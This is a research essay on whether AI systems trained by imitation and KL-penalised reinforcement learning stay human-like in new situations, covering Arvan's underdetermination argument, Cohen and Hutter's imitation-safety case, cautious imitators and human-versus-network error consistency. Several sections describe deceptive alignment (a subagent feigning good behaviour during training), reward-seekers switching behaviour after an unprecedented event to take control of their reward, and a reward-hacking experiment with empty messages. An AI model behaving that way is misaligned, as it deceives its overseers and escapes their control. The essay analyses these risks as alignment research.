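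The philosopher Marcus Arvan goes much further in Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* (2025), arguing that safety testing can at best create an illusion that developers have solved the problem. He says he has proved this in a paper in the journal *AI & Society*. In his example, a language model might have learned to tell people the truth, or to tell them the truth until it gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026 and then lie. Both possibilities fit all the data available before that midnight. The date has passed, but the argument works with any later one.

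Arvan adds that nobody has tested a language model that actually has power over humanity, so researchers have to extrapolate from simulations. In the academic paper, he argues that misalignment is always far more probable than alignment, because infinitely more misaligned functions than aligned ones fit any given data.

This last step is a mistake, since a large number of alternatives can have a small total probability. Suppose we give the rule "always tell the truth" a probability of one half, and the rule "start lying on day n" a probability of 1/2ⁿ⁺¹. There are infinitely many lying rules, but their probabilities also add up to one half. After N honest days, the only lying rules left are those that start later, and the probability of the truthful rule is 1/(1 + 2⁻ᴺ), which is more than 99.9 per cent after ten days.

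These starting probabilities are only an assumption, and the calculation works because each day of testing eliminates a rule. Testing cannot eliminate a rule under which the system starts lying when it controls a power grid, unless a test gives it control of one. Suppose this rule starts with a probability of 1 per cent, and the dated rules are reduced to 49 per cent to make room for it. Ten honest days would then raise its probability to about 2 per cent, because the tests eliminate dated rules but not this one. Arvan's example of power is therefore much better than his example of a date.

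A more general reply to Arvan is that if underdetermination alone made confidence an illusion, we could not trust people or scientific induction either. A nurse's twenty honest years fit the hypothesis that she is honest, but also the hypothesis that she is honest only until she gets the key to the drugs cabinet. Similarly, all past observations of gravity fit a law that changes tomorrow.

It would also undermine Arvan's own remedy. The only policy Scientific American quotes from him is the one he says already works for human beings, which is to use police, military and social practices to deter and correct misbehaviour. But the evidence that deterrence works is also finite, and it fits the rule "respond to deterrence until it no longer matters". If Arvan may assume that deterrence will keep working, developers may assume that some other tested regularities will continue.

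Arvan could answer that people have background knowledge about one another that they lack about language models. Nurses have similar bodies and upbringings, and employers have seen many people with keys, including some who stole. The question *do infinite alternatives make ai alignment impossible* on the discussion site LessWrong similarly suggests that simple explanations may be reliable for gravity, but that a language model's learning algorithm can have complex unintended consequences for its later behaviour. This worry is reasonable, but it does not show that testing is worthless, because the missing knowledge is about how such systems generalize, which researchers can study.

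### Learners favour some rules over others

The main counterargument to underdetermination is that learning algorithms have an inductive bias, meaning they are more likely to produce some of the rules that fit the data than others. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2017), Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained image classifiers on photographs with randomly assigned labels. The classifiers learned nearly all of these labels, so networks of this kind can store arbitrary answers. But when the same kinds of network were trained on the correct labels, they also did well on photographs they had not seen. A rule chosen at random from all those that fit the training photographs would almost never do this.

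Many researchers describe this bias as a preference for simplicity. One way to make that precise is to give each rule a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, where L is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. If adding "except when in control of a power grid" to a rule makes its shortest program 20 bits longer, the version with the exception gets about a millionth of the original rule's weight. If real learners had a bias like this, most grue-like rules would be too improbable to worry about.

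But Goodman's difficulty returns, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. In a language with basic terms for grue and bleen, the program for green is longer than the program for grue. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) makes the same point about modern networks, in which "simplicity" may mean smoothness or small parameters. It argues that preferring simplicity is a substantive assumption about which models are good, and that the choice of language is part of that assumption. Calling the preference Occam's razor does not show that it suits a particular problem.

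A learner's preference for simple rules can also lead it away from human behaviour. "Animal on grass" may be simpler for a network to compute than "cow", since it leaves out the details of the animal. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) raises the same concern about human values, which may involve many contingent rules, edge cases and fine moral distinctions. Even if the training data fully specified the right behaviour, a learner might settle on a simpler substitute that makes a few errors. *Patterning* (2026) mentions a similar hypothesis that reward models, which score answers in place of human judges, may learn to reward length partly because "longer is better" is less complex than a careful judgement of quality.

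A bias towards simplicity therefore makes hidden exceptions less likely, because an exception adds something to the human rule, but it makes shortcuts more likely, because a shortcut leaves something out. Shortcuts are at least easier to find by testing. A classifier that relies on grass to recognise cows will fail on cows in snow, on roads, in barns and on beaches, so a tester does not need to guess one exact situation.

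### The case that pure imitation is safe

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (*AI Magazine*), Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue that advanced imitation learners would probably not cause human extinction because they are trained to imitate people. They point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they did. An imitation learner that seized control and let humanity die out would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of a person and easy to distinguish from one, but an advanced imitation learner will probably imitate people well. Anyone who predicts otherwise should have to defend each step of the scenario carefully.

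The claim about control is weaker than it looks. Nobody has ever been able to take over the world, so the fact that nobody has done it is little evidence of what people would do if they could. The claim about extinction holds up better, since even most tyrants want people to rule. The claim that an advanced learner will imitate well needs to hold in situations without human examples. Low error on the training distribution does not establish that, so the case depends on showing that the specific ways imitation might fail are implausible. Cohen and Hutter examine six of them.

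The AI researcher David Krueger suggested in 2019 that "accomplish X optimally" is often a simpler idea than "accomplish X as a human would". In Cohen and Hutter's restatement, the simplest description of some human actions is that they are optimal, so an imitation learner acts optimally in similar contexts. This is dangerous because the optimal way to achieve almost anything may involve first gaining control over humanity.

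Cohen and Hutter reply that a predictor has to model the whole dataset, and that the rule "act as a human would, except in contexts A, B and C, where you should act optimally" is more complicated than "act as a human would". They also deny that human actions ever look optimal in the relevant sense. A writer who agonizes for hours over a sentence is easy to tell apart from an agent that takes over the world to make sure the sentence is good.

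The key premise is that one model of human behaviour covers all contexts more simply than a patchwork does. This is plausible for anything as extreme as a takeover, because the two descriptions make very different predictions about ordinary human effort. It is less convincing for small departures from human behaviour. Suppose the only accountants in the training data prepare simple tax returns and always find the lowest legal tax. "Minimize the tax" fits those returns as well as "do what an accountant does", and may well be simpler. On a complicated return, the system might choose an aggressive scheme that nearly every accountant would avoid. Cohen and Hutter do not need to rule out this case because their argument is about extinction, but anyone who wants the system to make human-like choices needs to rule it out.

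Another argument concerns deceptive alignment, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues described in 2019. Training might produce a network containing a subagent, a part that pursues its own goal. If the subagent represents the fact that training changes the network's parameters, it can make the network imitate people well during training to avoid being changed, then pursue its goal once the network is in use. Cohen and Hutter note that the original paper discusses reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, and that the imitation version is an adaptation.

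They object that a subagent only needs to model the computation it takes part in, which ends when the network produces its prediction. Nothing in the training task requires it to represent a lasting world in which it will later have a chance to act. They also argue that the subagent would not survive training. Some part of the network must work out what a person would do, and during training the subagent only approves that part's output. A constant "yes" would have the same effect, so training would tend to replace the subagent or reuse its parameters for something that improves the predictions.

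Cohen and Hutter's argument depends on the premise that training erodes a component that contributes nothing to accuracy. Training does not do this automatically, because the training data are also a finite test. If changing the parameters θ in some direction altered the output f_θ(x) for situations outside the training data but left it the same for every training example, the training loss would be flat in that direction, and fitting the data would not remove the component. The argument therefore works only if the subagent's parameters overlap with ones that affect the training predictions, or if the learner has a separate bias against useless machinery. Many developers do add such a bias, by shrinking all parameters slightly at each step. Cohen and Hutter admit that their argument depends on the network's design and is not conclusive, and they put more trust in arguments that don't depend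 on the design.

Their defence covers systems that only imitate, which they contrast with agents that learn to plan over the long term and to be as competent as possible. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) describe leading language models as reinforcement learners that a penalty keeps close to an imitator, and prove a result about how such imitators behave in unprecedented situations. So even a fully successful defence of pure imitation would not automatically apply to the systems most people use.

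### What the bias must be like

The conditions under which test results do extend can be stated fairly exactly. Take all the rules that fit the training data and pass the tests, and weight each by how likely the learner was to arrive at it. For some new situation, let G be the total weight of the rules that stay human-like there and B the total weight of those that depart. The chance of a departure is

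B / (G + B).

More testing lowers this chance only if it removes rules from B. The learner's bias must therefore either make departures improbable from the start or ensure that a rule that departs in the new situation nearly always fails some test too. The rule that relies on grass meets the second condition once the tests include cows in varied surroundings. A rule with an exception for controlling a power grid may pass every test that anyone can safely run, in which case only the bias can make it improbable.

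A preference for simplicity will keep a learner human-like in untested situations only if human-like rules are simple in the learner's own representations, so that adding an exception makes them more complex. The training data must also be varied enough that the available shortcuts produce errors. Both conditions require the learner to represent situations similarly to people, grouping them in roughly the same way, though it need not share a person's full mechanism.

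The test results that such a bias is supposed to extend cannot also be evidence that a learner has it. Researchers could look for the bias inside the system. They could also train many systems by the same procedure, leave one kind of situation out of the training data, and count how many systems behave differently from people in that situation. If 300 independently trained systems all stayed human-like, the researchers could be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of systems trained this way would depart from human behaviour in that kind of situation. To apply the result to another kind of situation, they would have to assume that the procedure generalizes in the same way there. That assumption becomes more reasonable as they withhold more varied situations, but they can only withhold situations they have thought of.

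## What can be proved about imitation in new situations

The calculation with 300 systems applies a general rule about sampling. If a system fails on a share p of cases, its chance of passing n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops below 5 per cent once p exceeds about 3/n. After n tests without a failure, a tester can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. This is a simple guarantee, meaning a claim that follows from stated assumptions and limits how often a system can fail. It assumes that the tests come from the same distribution as the cases the system will handle in use.

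If a system gives a human-like answer in 10,000 such tests in a row, the bound on its failure rate is 0.0003. If some inputs are up to 1,000 times more frequent in use than in testing, all the failures could lie among those inputs, so the bound rises to 1,000 × 0.0003 = 0.3. Ten million tests without a failure would bring it back to 0.0003. But no number of tests gives a bound for inputs that the tests could never produce, because the system could fail on all of them and still pass every test.

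A guarantee for new situations therefore needs a further assumption, usually about how people's answers there relate to their answers in familiar situations.

### Inputs from a different source

The best-known result of this kind comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. For a learner that chooses one rule from a fixed class, they proved that

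error in use ≤ error on the training distribution + ½d + λ.

The term ½d measures how much the inputs have changed, judged by how often the learner's rules disagree with one another. It is the largest difference, across all pairs of rules in the class, between how often the two rules disagree on training inputs and how often they disagree on inputs in use. A rule that relies on grass and a rule that relies on the animal might disagree on 2 per cent of ordinary photographs and 90 per cent of beach photographs. That pair alone makes ½d at least 0.88, so the bound permits an error rate of 88 per cent or more. Developers can estimate ½d without human labels because it depends only on the inputs.

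The term λ is the smallest sum of the errors on training inputs and new inputs that any single rule in the class could achieve. Suppose a shop's customers make the same refund requests as last month, but a new manager has told the assistants to grant the ones they used to refuse and refuse the ones they used to grant. The inputs have not changed, so ½d is zero, yet a system that copied the assistants perfectly last month now gets every request wrong. Any answer a rule gives to a request is wrong for one of the two months, so λ is 1 and the bound still holds.

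To find λ, a tester needs people's answers to the new inputs, and with those answers the tester could check the system directly. Without them, the tester has to assume a value for λ. This is safe for cows on beaches, since people use the word "cow" in the same way there. It is much less safe for an assistant whose memory the hospital erases at midnight, because nobody knows what people would do in that situation.

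### Learners that may decline to answer

A learner can leave some questions to a person. Suppose shop assistants grant refunds up to a certain number of days after the deadline and refuse them after that. In the training examples, they grant a refund at three days and refuse one at ten, so any cut-off between three and ten days fits. If a customer is forty days late, all these cut-offs lead to a refusal, so the system can refuse even though it has no example near forty. If a customer is six days late, some of the cut-offs lead to a refund and others to a refusal, so the system should pass the request to a person.

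Goldwasser and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, proved that a learner that can decline to answer can keep its error rate low on arbitrary new inputs, even ones an adversary picks, while rarely declining on the training distribution. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, studied learners that first examine a batch of new inputs. Such a learner either reports that the inputs have shifted or produces a classifier guaranteed to have low error on them, and it must not report a shift when there is none.

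Neither approach needs human answers to the new inputs, which is an advance on the bound with λ. But in their basic form both assume that the human rule belongs to a class the developers specified in advance, and the efficient algorithms in the second paper cover fairly simple classes, such as rules that divide the inputs with a flat boundary. There is also no useful limit on how often a cautious learner declines when the inputs are very unfamiliar, so it may decline every time.

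The weak point is the assumption that the class contains the true rule. Shop assistants might make an exception for a customer who spent the month in hospital, in which case the true rule is not a cut-off. Every cut-off the system considers then gives the same wrong answer for that customer at forty days, and because they agree, the system would give that answer confidently.

### Errors that build up

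The results so far treat each case separately, but an imitation learner that acts over time changes its own later inputs, like the car that drifts onto the verge. Ross and Bagnell analysed this in 2010. Suppose a journey has T steps, and an imitator makes a mistake with probability ε per step in the situations a human driver gets into. After one mistake it may be in a situation that no recording covers, and in the worst case it errs at every remaining step. Adding up these mistakes over the journey gives a bound on total mistakes that grows as T²ε. With T = 1,000 and ε = 0.0001, an imitator that always returned to the human course would make Tε = 0.1 mistakes per journey, whereas T²ε is 100.

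Ross and Bagnell also found a training method that reduces the bound to about Tε if a driver can correct any single mistake fairly quickly. A year later, Ross and two colleagues proposed letting the imitator drive during training and asking the person what they would have done in the situations it reached, so that the recordings would include cars on the roadside verge.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that plain copying can do much better than T²ε suggests if training uses the loss function that language models use, which penalizes an imitator for giving low probability to what the person did. They analyzed the probability that a whole journey departs from the human one. If the learner's class includes the person's policy and the total possible loss in a journey is limited, the expected loss over the journey need not grow with T. However, Simchowitz,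 Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that for continuous actions such as steering angles, the errors of smooth, deterministic imitators can grow exponentially with T, even when the system they control is stable.

Nearly all of this theory assumes that the learner can start again. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, contrast a driver who gets a new car after each crash, and so can start again, with a driver who has only one car. Their other example is a sales representative who emails potential clients. Nobody can restart a relationship with a client, and a simulation could not anticipate everything that clients want.

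The bounds also take ε as given. They compare an imitator with a person on the same kind of journey, and if the roads change, ε can change by any amount.

### How a penalty keeps a system close to an imitator

Developers of leading language models first train an imitator to predict text. They then train it further to earn a reward, often from a reward model, minus a penalty for departing from the original imitator. They usually measure this departure with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a system π and an imitator ρ, this is the average of log(π/ρ) over what π does. If π is certain to do something to which ρ gives a probability of 1/8, the divergence is 3 bits.

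Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) explain in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that training on reward without the penalty favours a system that produces only the highest-scoring output, even if the reward perfectly captures what people prefer. In the shop, where some assistants refuse a late refund, some ask the manager and some pay, the system would give the same answer every time.

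With the penalty, the best achievable system gives an output x the probability

π(x) = ρ(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

where r is the reward, β sets the strength of the penalty and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian updating, with the imitator as the starting belief and the reward as evidence. This preserves some of the imitator's variety and never gives positive probability to an output that the imitator rules out.

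But the same formula can make rare behaviour common. Suppose the imitator does something odd once in 1,000 times, the odd behaviour earns a reward of 1 while everything else earns 0, and β is 0.1. The exponential multiplies the weight of the odd behaviour by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, which raises its probability from 0.1 per cent to 96 per cent. The penalty therefore protects well only if the imitator assigns extremely low probabilities to everything people would not do.

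### Theorem 1, step by step

In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen and colleagues prove that an ideal Bayesian imitator cannot assign such low probabilities after an unprecedented event. Their imitator considers every program that might be generating the person's actions. Each program starts with the simplicity weight 2⁻ᴸ described earlier, and Bayes' rule raises or lowers that weight as the person acts. This method, called Solomonoff induction, is a standard ideal of careful, open-minded learning, though no computer can carry it out exactly.

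Let E be an event that has never happened, such as the system gaining control of a power grid. The proof runs as follows:

1. Take any program s that models the person. Build a second program, s′, that does what s does until E happens and from then on seeks as much reward as possible.
2. The extra code in s′ has to describe E, the reward and how good a result to aim for, plus a fixed amount of code to join the parts. Call its total length Δ bits. Then s′ starts with at least 2⁻ᐞ times the weight of s, where the exponent is Δ.
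3. Since E has not happened, s and s′ have made identical predictions about everything the person has done, so the training data cannot have changed the ratio of their weights.
4. The same construction works for every s. When E happens, the programs that switch to seeking reward therefore hold at least a share of 1/2 to the power of Δ of the total weight.
5. It follows that the imitator gives any course of action at least that fraction of the probability that a reward-maximizer gives it. The divergence of the reward-maximizer from the imitator is at most Δ bits in total, however long it continues.

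A system that seeks reward under a KL limit can therefore imitate people until E, without using any of the divergence the limit allows, and then switch to behavior that gains more reward. If the system would gain the most reward by taking control of the reward's source, the limit may not prevent that, even if no person in the training data would have done it.

Suppose that Δ is 200 bits and the system takes a million actions after the event. The average divergence is 0.0002 bits per action. A developer who monitors the average would probably dismiss this as negligible, even though the system may behave unlike a person from the first action onwards. Most of the 200 bits can come from the first few actions. The programs that switch to seeking reward have predicted those actions well, so their weight rises, and the imitator then gives high probability to further reward-seeking actions.

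The derivation gives a bound of Δ bits, which is 0.693Δ nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). For a total of 200 bits, this is about 139 nats. The theorem as stated, however, divides the sum by log 2, which with natural logarithms would give 289 nats. It seems to divide by mistake where it should multiply, which makes the stated bound looser than necessary but not false.

More training data does not remove the problem. As the data grows, it covers more of the simple events, so the simplest event that has not yet happened takes more bits to describe. But Cohen and colleagues prove that this number of bits eventually grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. "The trillionth action" is a very short description of something that most systems have never experienced. The researchers compare this with driverless cars, whose developers have enormous datasets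 and still encounter unprecedented road conditions.

Limiting total variation distance instead of KL divergence does not help either. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two systems give to the same set of outcomes. Under such a limit, the only actions that become more likely are ones that maximize reward, even if the original imitator copies the person perfectly.

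The proof needs only a small probability of abnormal behaviour that the imitator cannot rule out, because a reward-seeker looks for exactly that behaviour. It therefore still applies if the imitator gives normal human behaviour nearly all the probability in a strange situation, as perhaps a system able to predict reward there could. Reward can also be easier to extend to new situations than behaviour. For example, winning a game of chess on an unfamiliar board clearly deserves a reward, even if nobody knows how a person would play on it.

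A better objection is that the theorem shows only that a low-divergence policy with high reward exists. Training might never find that policy, real networks are not Solomonoff inductors, and the fixed part of Δ depends on the programming language and could be large. A strict enough limit on total divergence would also exclude the policy in the proof. The theorem is therefore a reason to distrust the penalty as a guarantee for capable reward-seekers, but it is weaker evidence about how any particular model will behave.

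### The experiment with a silent teacher

In 2024, Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral, a language model released in 2023. The system under training played a teacher in a written conversation, and an unmodified copy of Mixtral played the student. A separate small model scored how positive each of the student's replies sounded, from 0 to 1, and that score was the teacher's reward. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens (words or pieces of words).

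The researchers built the teacher so that its total divergence from Mixtral over a conversation could not exceed a budget of 10 or 20 nats. They raised the budget gradually over the first three million of six million training steps. They ran three experiments with the 20-nat budget and four with the 10-nat budget, and discarded one of the four because its teacher had learned to earn much less reward than the others.

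The teachers learned to send empty messages. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5, so a rapid exchange of empty messages earned a steady reward. The teacher used much of its budget at the start to establish this pattern and needed very little to continue it. With a budget of 20 nats, it also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more empty messages into the conversation.

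The researchers used another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, to compare transcripts. It preferred the original Mixtral teacher to the 10-nat teacher in 84.7 per cent of pairs and to the 20-nat teacher in 88.7 per cent. It also judged the original more complex and unpredictable than the 20-nat teacher in 96 per cent of pairs.

An average of 10 nats corresponds to behaviour with a probability of about one in 22,000. The researchers doubted that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who stays silent with a student who writes "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, Mixtral overestimated how often people stay silent, and the reward-seeker exploited the error.

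They also trained teachers on conversations twice as long with the same total budget, which halved the average allowance per token. Silence was about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20. So the average divergence per token was a poor guide to how far the teacher had departed from human behaviour.

The experiment supports the claim that a reward-seeker can steer an imitator into simple, unlikely behaviour with little penalty. It does not test the theorem's central case, because it included no unprecedented event and because silence is inherently simple, whereas the dangerous behaviour in the proof is simple because "maximize the reward" is a short instruction. The researchers acknowledged this difference and said that both the base model and the training were too weak for a direct test. The models are also old now, so the percentages are no guide to current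 systems.

### Why a pure imitator is in a different position

Cohen and Hutter's defence of pure imitation is consistent with this theorem, which they also worked on. A pure imitator chooses each action with the probability it predicts for that action. If it gives a weight of 2⁻²⁰⁰ to programs that switch to seeking reward, its chance of behaving like one is about 6 in 10⁶¹, whereas a reward-seeker under a 200-bit limit can behave like one every time.

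The protection disappears once somebody selects among the imitator's outputs. An operator who draws 1,000 answers from a pure imitator and keeps the highest-scoring one is adding a search for reward that was absent from training. An answer with a probability of one in 1,000 has a 63 per cent chance of being among those candidates.

The argument from small probabilities covers only behaviour that is much more complicated to describe than the human behaviour it replaces, so it does not exclude smaller departures such as the aggressive tax scheme.

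### An imitator that asks for help

The remedy is to make the imitator underestimate probabilities when it is uncertain. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda designed an imitator that starts with a list of possible models of a person and updates their weights each time the person makes a choice. At each step it ranks the models by weight. It keeps each model whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it, where α is a small number the developers set. The imitator then gives each action the lowest probability that any remaining model assigns to it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the person to choose.

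Suppose two models of a shop assistant remain. When a customer asks for a late refund, the first model gives a 60 per cent chance that the assistant refuses, 30 per cent that he asks the manager and 10 per cent that he pays. The second gives 50, 20 and 30 per cent. The imitator uses the lower probability for each action, so it refuses 50 per cent of the time, asks the manager 20 per cent of the time and pays 10 per cent of the time. In the remaining 20 per cent of cases, it calls a real assistant to decide.

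The central guarantee is that the imitator will never choose an action on its own more often than the person would, so it will never choose one that the person would never take. This holds as long as the true model of the person is among those the imitator keeps, because the lowest probability those models assign to any action then can't be higher than the true one. If w is the true model's starting weight, the chance that the true model stays in the set forever is at least 1 − α/w. Setting α to a thousandth of w makes this at least 99.9 per cent.

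This reverses the effect of rules with hidden exceptions. A model that matches the person until the system controls a power grid can have any weight, and no past data can eliminate it. But once the exception applies, its disagreement with the true model can only lower the imitator's probabilities and cause a request for help. The forum post that presented the result was titled *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. Inner alignment means ensuring that a trained system does not acquire a goal of its own. The title is fair only if the theorem's assumptions hold.

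Asking would be a trivial solution if the imitator asked every time. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda therefore also bounded the requests. If θ is the probability of asking at a given step and A is the number of possible actions, then the expected sum of θ³ over all future steps is at most

A · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12).

Since the sum is finite, requests for help must become rarer, though they may never stop. In a simulated travel agency, the imitator recommended restaurants to three fussy clients, who left if the recommendations clearly did not match their tastes. There were 531,441 possible models of the human agent. Over 20 runs, the imitator asked for help in an average of about 487 of 32,768 steps, and no client ever left. About three-eighths of the steps called for a recommendation, so it asked for help with roughly 4 per cent of recommendations.

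The proven bounds are far weaker than this performance. If all the models start with equal weight, the bound on the sum is about 2 × 10⁵⁰ for the agency's 17 possible actions and α of 10⁻¹⁴. Another theorem limits the probability of any event that would have been very unlikely with the person in charge throughout. With the same settings, that limit falls below 1 only for events whose probability with the person in charge is under about e^(−6 × 10¹⁹). In practice, it therefore covers only events the person would never cause. The simulation was also a mild test, because the same three clients kept returning and no new kind appeared.

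The most important assumption is that the imitator's list contains the true model of the person. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda admit that this is unrealistic in many settings. A list of all computable programs would make the assumption plausible, but the procedure would then be far too slow to run, and w could be so small that the bound on requests is useless. They also offer no general way to estimate w, which developers need in order to set α.

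Their stronger results assume that the world responds to an action in the same way no matter who chose it. But a nurse's promise to return may reassure a frightened patient when the same words from a machine would not, so events can diverge even if the imitation is perfect.

Finally, a person has to be available indefinitely to answer the system's requests. This is reasonable for restaurant recommendations but difficult for a system that acts a hundred times faster than people. The requests will also cluster in situations that are new to the person too, where the person's answer would be human by definition but might be hasty or mistaken.

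The same idea fixes the penalty on reward-seekers. Cohen and colleagues prove that if the cautious imitator never gives an action more probability than the person does, any system within a given KL limit of the imitator is also within that limit of the person. They describe the change as replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do". Sometimes no course of action satisfies the limit, and the system must then stop or ask. Staying close to human behaviour may also prevent it from finding better methods than people use. The researchers had no practical way to build the cautious imitator. A group of separately trained models might approximate it, but the researchers were reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe was possible without a strong argument that the group covered all the relevant possibilities.

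Related proposals apply this caution directly to harm. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, consider a guardrail that estimates, at run time, an upper limit on the probability that an AI system's next action will violate a safety specification. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, describe a reward-seeking agent that treats a very large loss, −L, as possible, although its real rewards lie between 0 and 1. Suppose L is 100 and the agent already earns 0.9. A novel scheme with a 99 per cent chance of earning 1 and a 1 per cent chance of losing 100 is worth −0.01 on average, so the agent keeps to its familiar behaviour.

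These designs could make a system safer without making it human-like. Someone has to supply the guardrail's specification, and an agent that avoids novel schemes may still pursue familiar ones in a way no person would.

### Is learning to be human-like impossible?

All these results assume that a learner can find a good model of people. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* to have proved that this is intractable, meaning that the time or other resources required grow too fast for any practical method. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can draw as many perfect examples of human behaviour as she likes and use any method of machine learning. She has to find a program, below a certain size, that behaves acceptably in new situations from the same distribution noticeably more often than it would by chance.

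The proof shows that a fast method for this task would also solve a class of problems called NP-hard, for which most computer scientists believe no fast method exists. If the argument worked, it would be a much stronger objection than underdetermination, because it concerns the training distribution itself and a very low standard of success.

Michael Guerzhoy replied in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024) that the proof relies on an unjustified assumption about the examples. The proof shows that no fast method succeeds for every distribution of situations and behaviours that the definitions allow. Dr Ingenia needs to succeed only for the distribution that people produce, which may have a lot of structure that makes it easier to learn. Similarly, packing parcels into the fewest vans is NP-hard in general, but couriers load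 their vans well enough because real parcels are rarely the worst case.

Guerzhoy's reply seems right, and it leaves the intractability claim unproved, though it does not show that human-like behaviour is easy to learn. He identifies two obstacles to repairing the proof. First, a particular learner may have inductive biases that suit human behaviour even if they would fail on arbitrary rules. Second, a proof about human-like behaviour needs a precise definition of it, and cognitive science has so far supplied one only for narrow tasks such as choosing between gambles.

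## Comparing people and machines on altered images and unusual game positions

Object recognition is another task narrow enough that researchers can define human-like behaviour exactly, because they can show a person and a network the same picture and compare their labels. Researchers have compared people and machines on altered pictures for about a decade, longer than on any other kind of input outside the training distribution. An image classifier is only a rough analogy for an AI system that acts in the world, but its failures are easy to identify.

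In the basic experiment, researchers take ordinary photographs and blur them, add noise, lower the contrast, replace an object's texture, or fill in its outline to leave a black silhouette. People and networks then classify the same altered images using the same set of categories. In the most widely used version, people see each image for 200 milliseconds and choose among 16 categories such as car, dog and chair. The short viewing time leads people to make enough errors to compare with the networks' errors.

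*A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance* (Dodge and Karam, 2017) is an early comparison of people and neural networks on distorted photographs. The networks matched or beat people on good photographs but did much worse than people on distorted ones. At high levels of distortion, the networks' errors also correlated fairly weakly with people's. The weak correlation matters more here than the difference in accuracy, because a network could be as accurate as people overall and still fail on images that people find easy.

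### Counting shared errors

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced a measure of shared errors, error consistency. It counts how often two observers are both right or both wrong about an image, and corrects for chance:

error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Suppose two observers each classify 90 of 100 images correctly. If their errors were unrelated, they would be expected to both be right on 81 images and both wrong on one, so the expected agreement is 0.82. If they actually agree on 86 images, their error consistency is (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.22. They then share three of their ten errors, compared with one expected by chance. A score of 1 would mean they err on exactly the same images.

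Geirhos and colleagues compared people with sixteen standard networks. Some of the images combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. On these images, the average error consistency was 0.33 between two people but only 0.07 between a person and ResNet-50, a standard network. AlexNet, a much less accurate network from 2012, scored 0.08, so years of progress in classification had not made the networks' errors more like people's. CORnet-S, whose designers had modelled it on the visual system of primates, also scored 0.07. It shared far more errors with ResNet-50 (0.71) than with any person. Silhouettes were a partial exception, because more accurate networks shared more errors with people on those images.

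The human pattern of errors appears early in life. *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness* (2022) compared adults with children aged four to six and seven to nine. On distorted images, the average error consistency between people of different age groups was 0.36, compared with 0.13 between networks and people. This suggests that the pattern probably does not depend on decades of visual experience.

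Error consistency ignores which wrong answer an observer gives. If a person calls a bear a dog and a network calls it a truck, that counts as agreement. A high score also does not establish a shared mechanism, since two systems can make the same errors by different methods, like the child who never carries and the device that adds from the left.

A low score is harder to interpret when one observer is much more accurate than the other. If people are right on 72 per cent of images and a network on 95 per cent, the score cannot exceed about 0.24, even if people misclassify every image that the network does. A network that made no errors would score zero, but few users would object to that difference from people.

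### How much of the gap remains

Many recent networks train on huge collections of web images, some already blurred or noisy, so the older alterations may no longer be out of distribution for them. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) designed new distortions for these networks in *LAION-C*. They found that error consistency between networks and people ranged from 0.15 to 0.45, and concluded that humans and machines still behaved quite differently. The best networks now outperform people on some distortions, so the differences can no longer be explained by networks being worse at the task.

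Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, found that blurring the images closed part of the gap between people and networks on an older benchmark. On the benchmark's 17 sets of altered images, people's average error consistency with one another was 0.43. The best networks had reached 0.28 (a version of OpenCLIP, which learned from images and their captions) and 0.31 (Imagen, an image generator that other researchers had used as a classifier). Blurring the images before giving them to OpenCLIP raised its score to 0.37 without further training.

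The human eye and early visual processing remove fine detail, especially during a short glance, so the networks had been receiving detail that people never saw. The researchers tried many strengths of blur on the benchmark itself, which could have produced a lucky result, but a filter based on separate measurements of human vision scored almost as high, at 0.365. About half of the gap between Imagen and people therefore seems to come from unequal input rather than a different way of recognizing objects. The blur also lowered OpenCLIP's accuracy from 78 to 72 per cent, the human level on this benchmark.

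Small differences between networks' scores mean little. Klein, Meyen and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for earlier results on the same benchmark in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025). People still agreed with one another more than networks agreed with people, but each network's interval overlapped those of its neighbours in the ranking.

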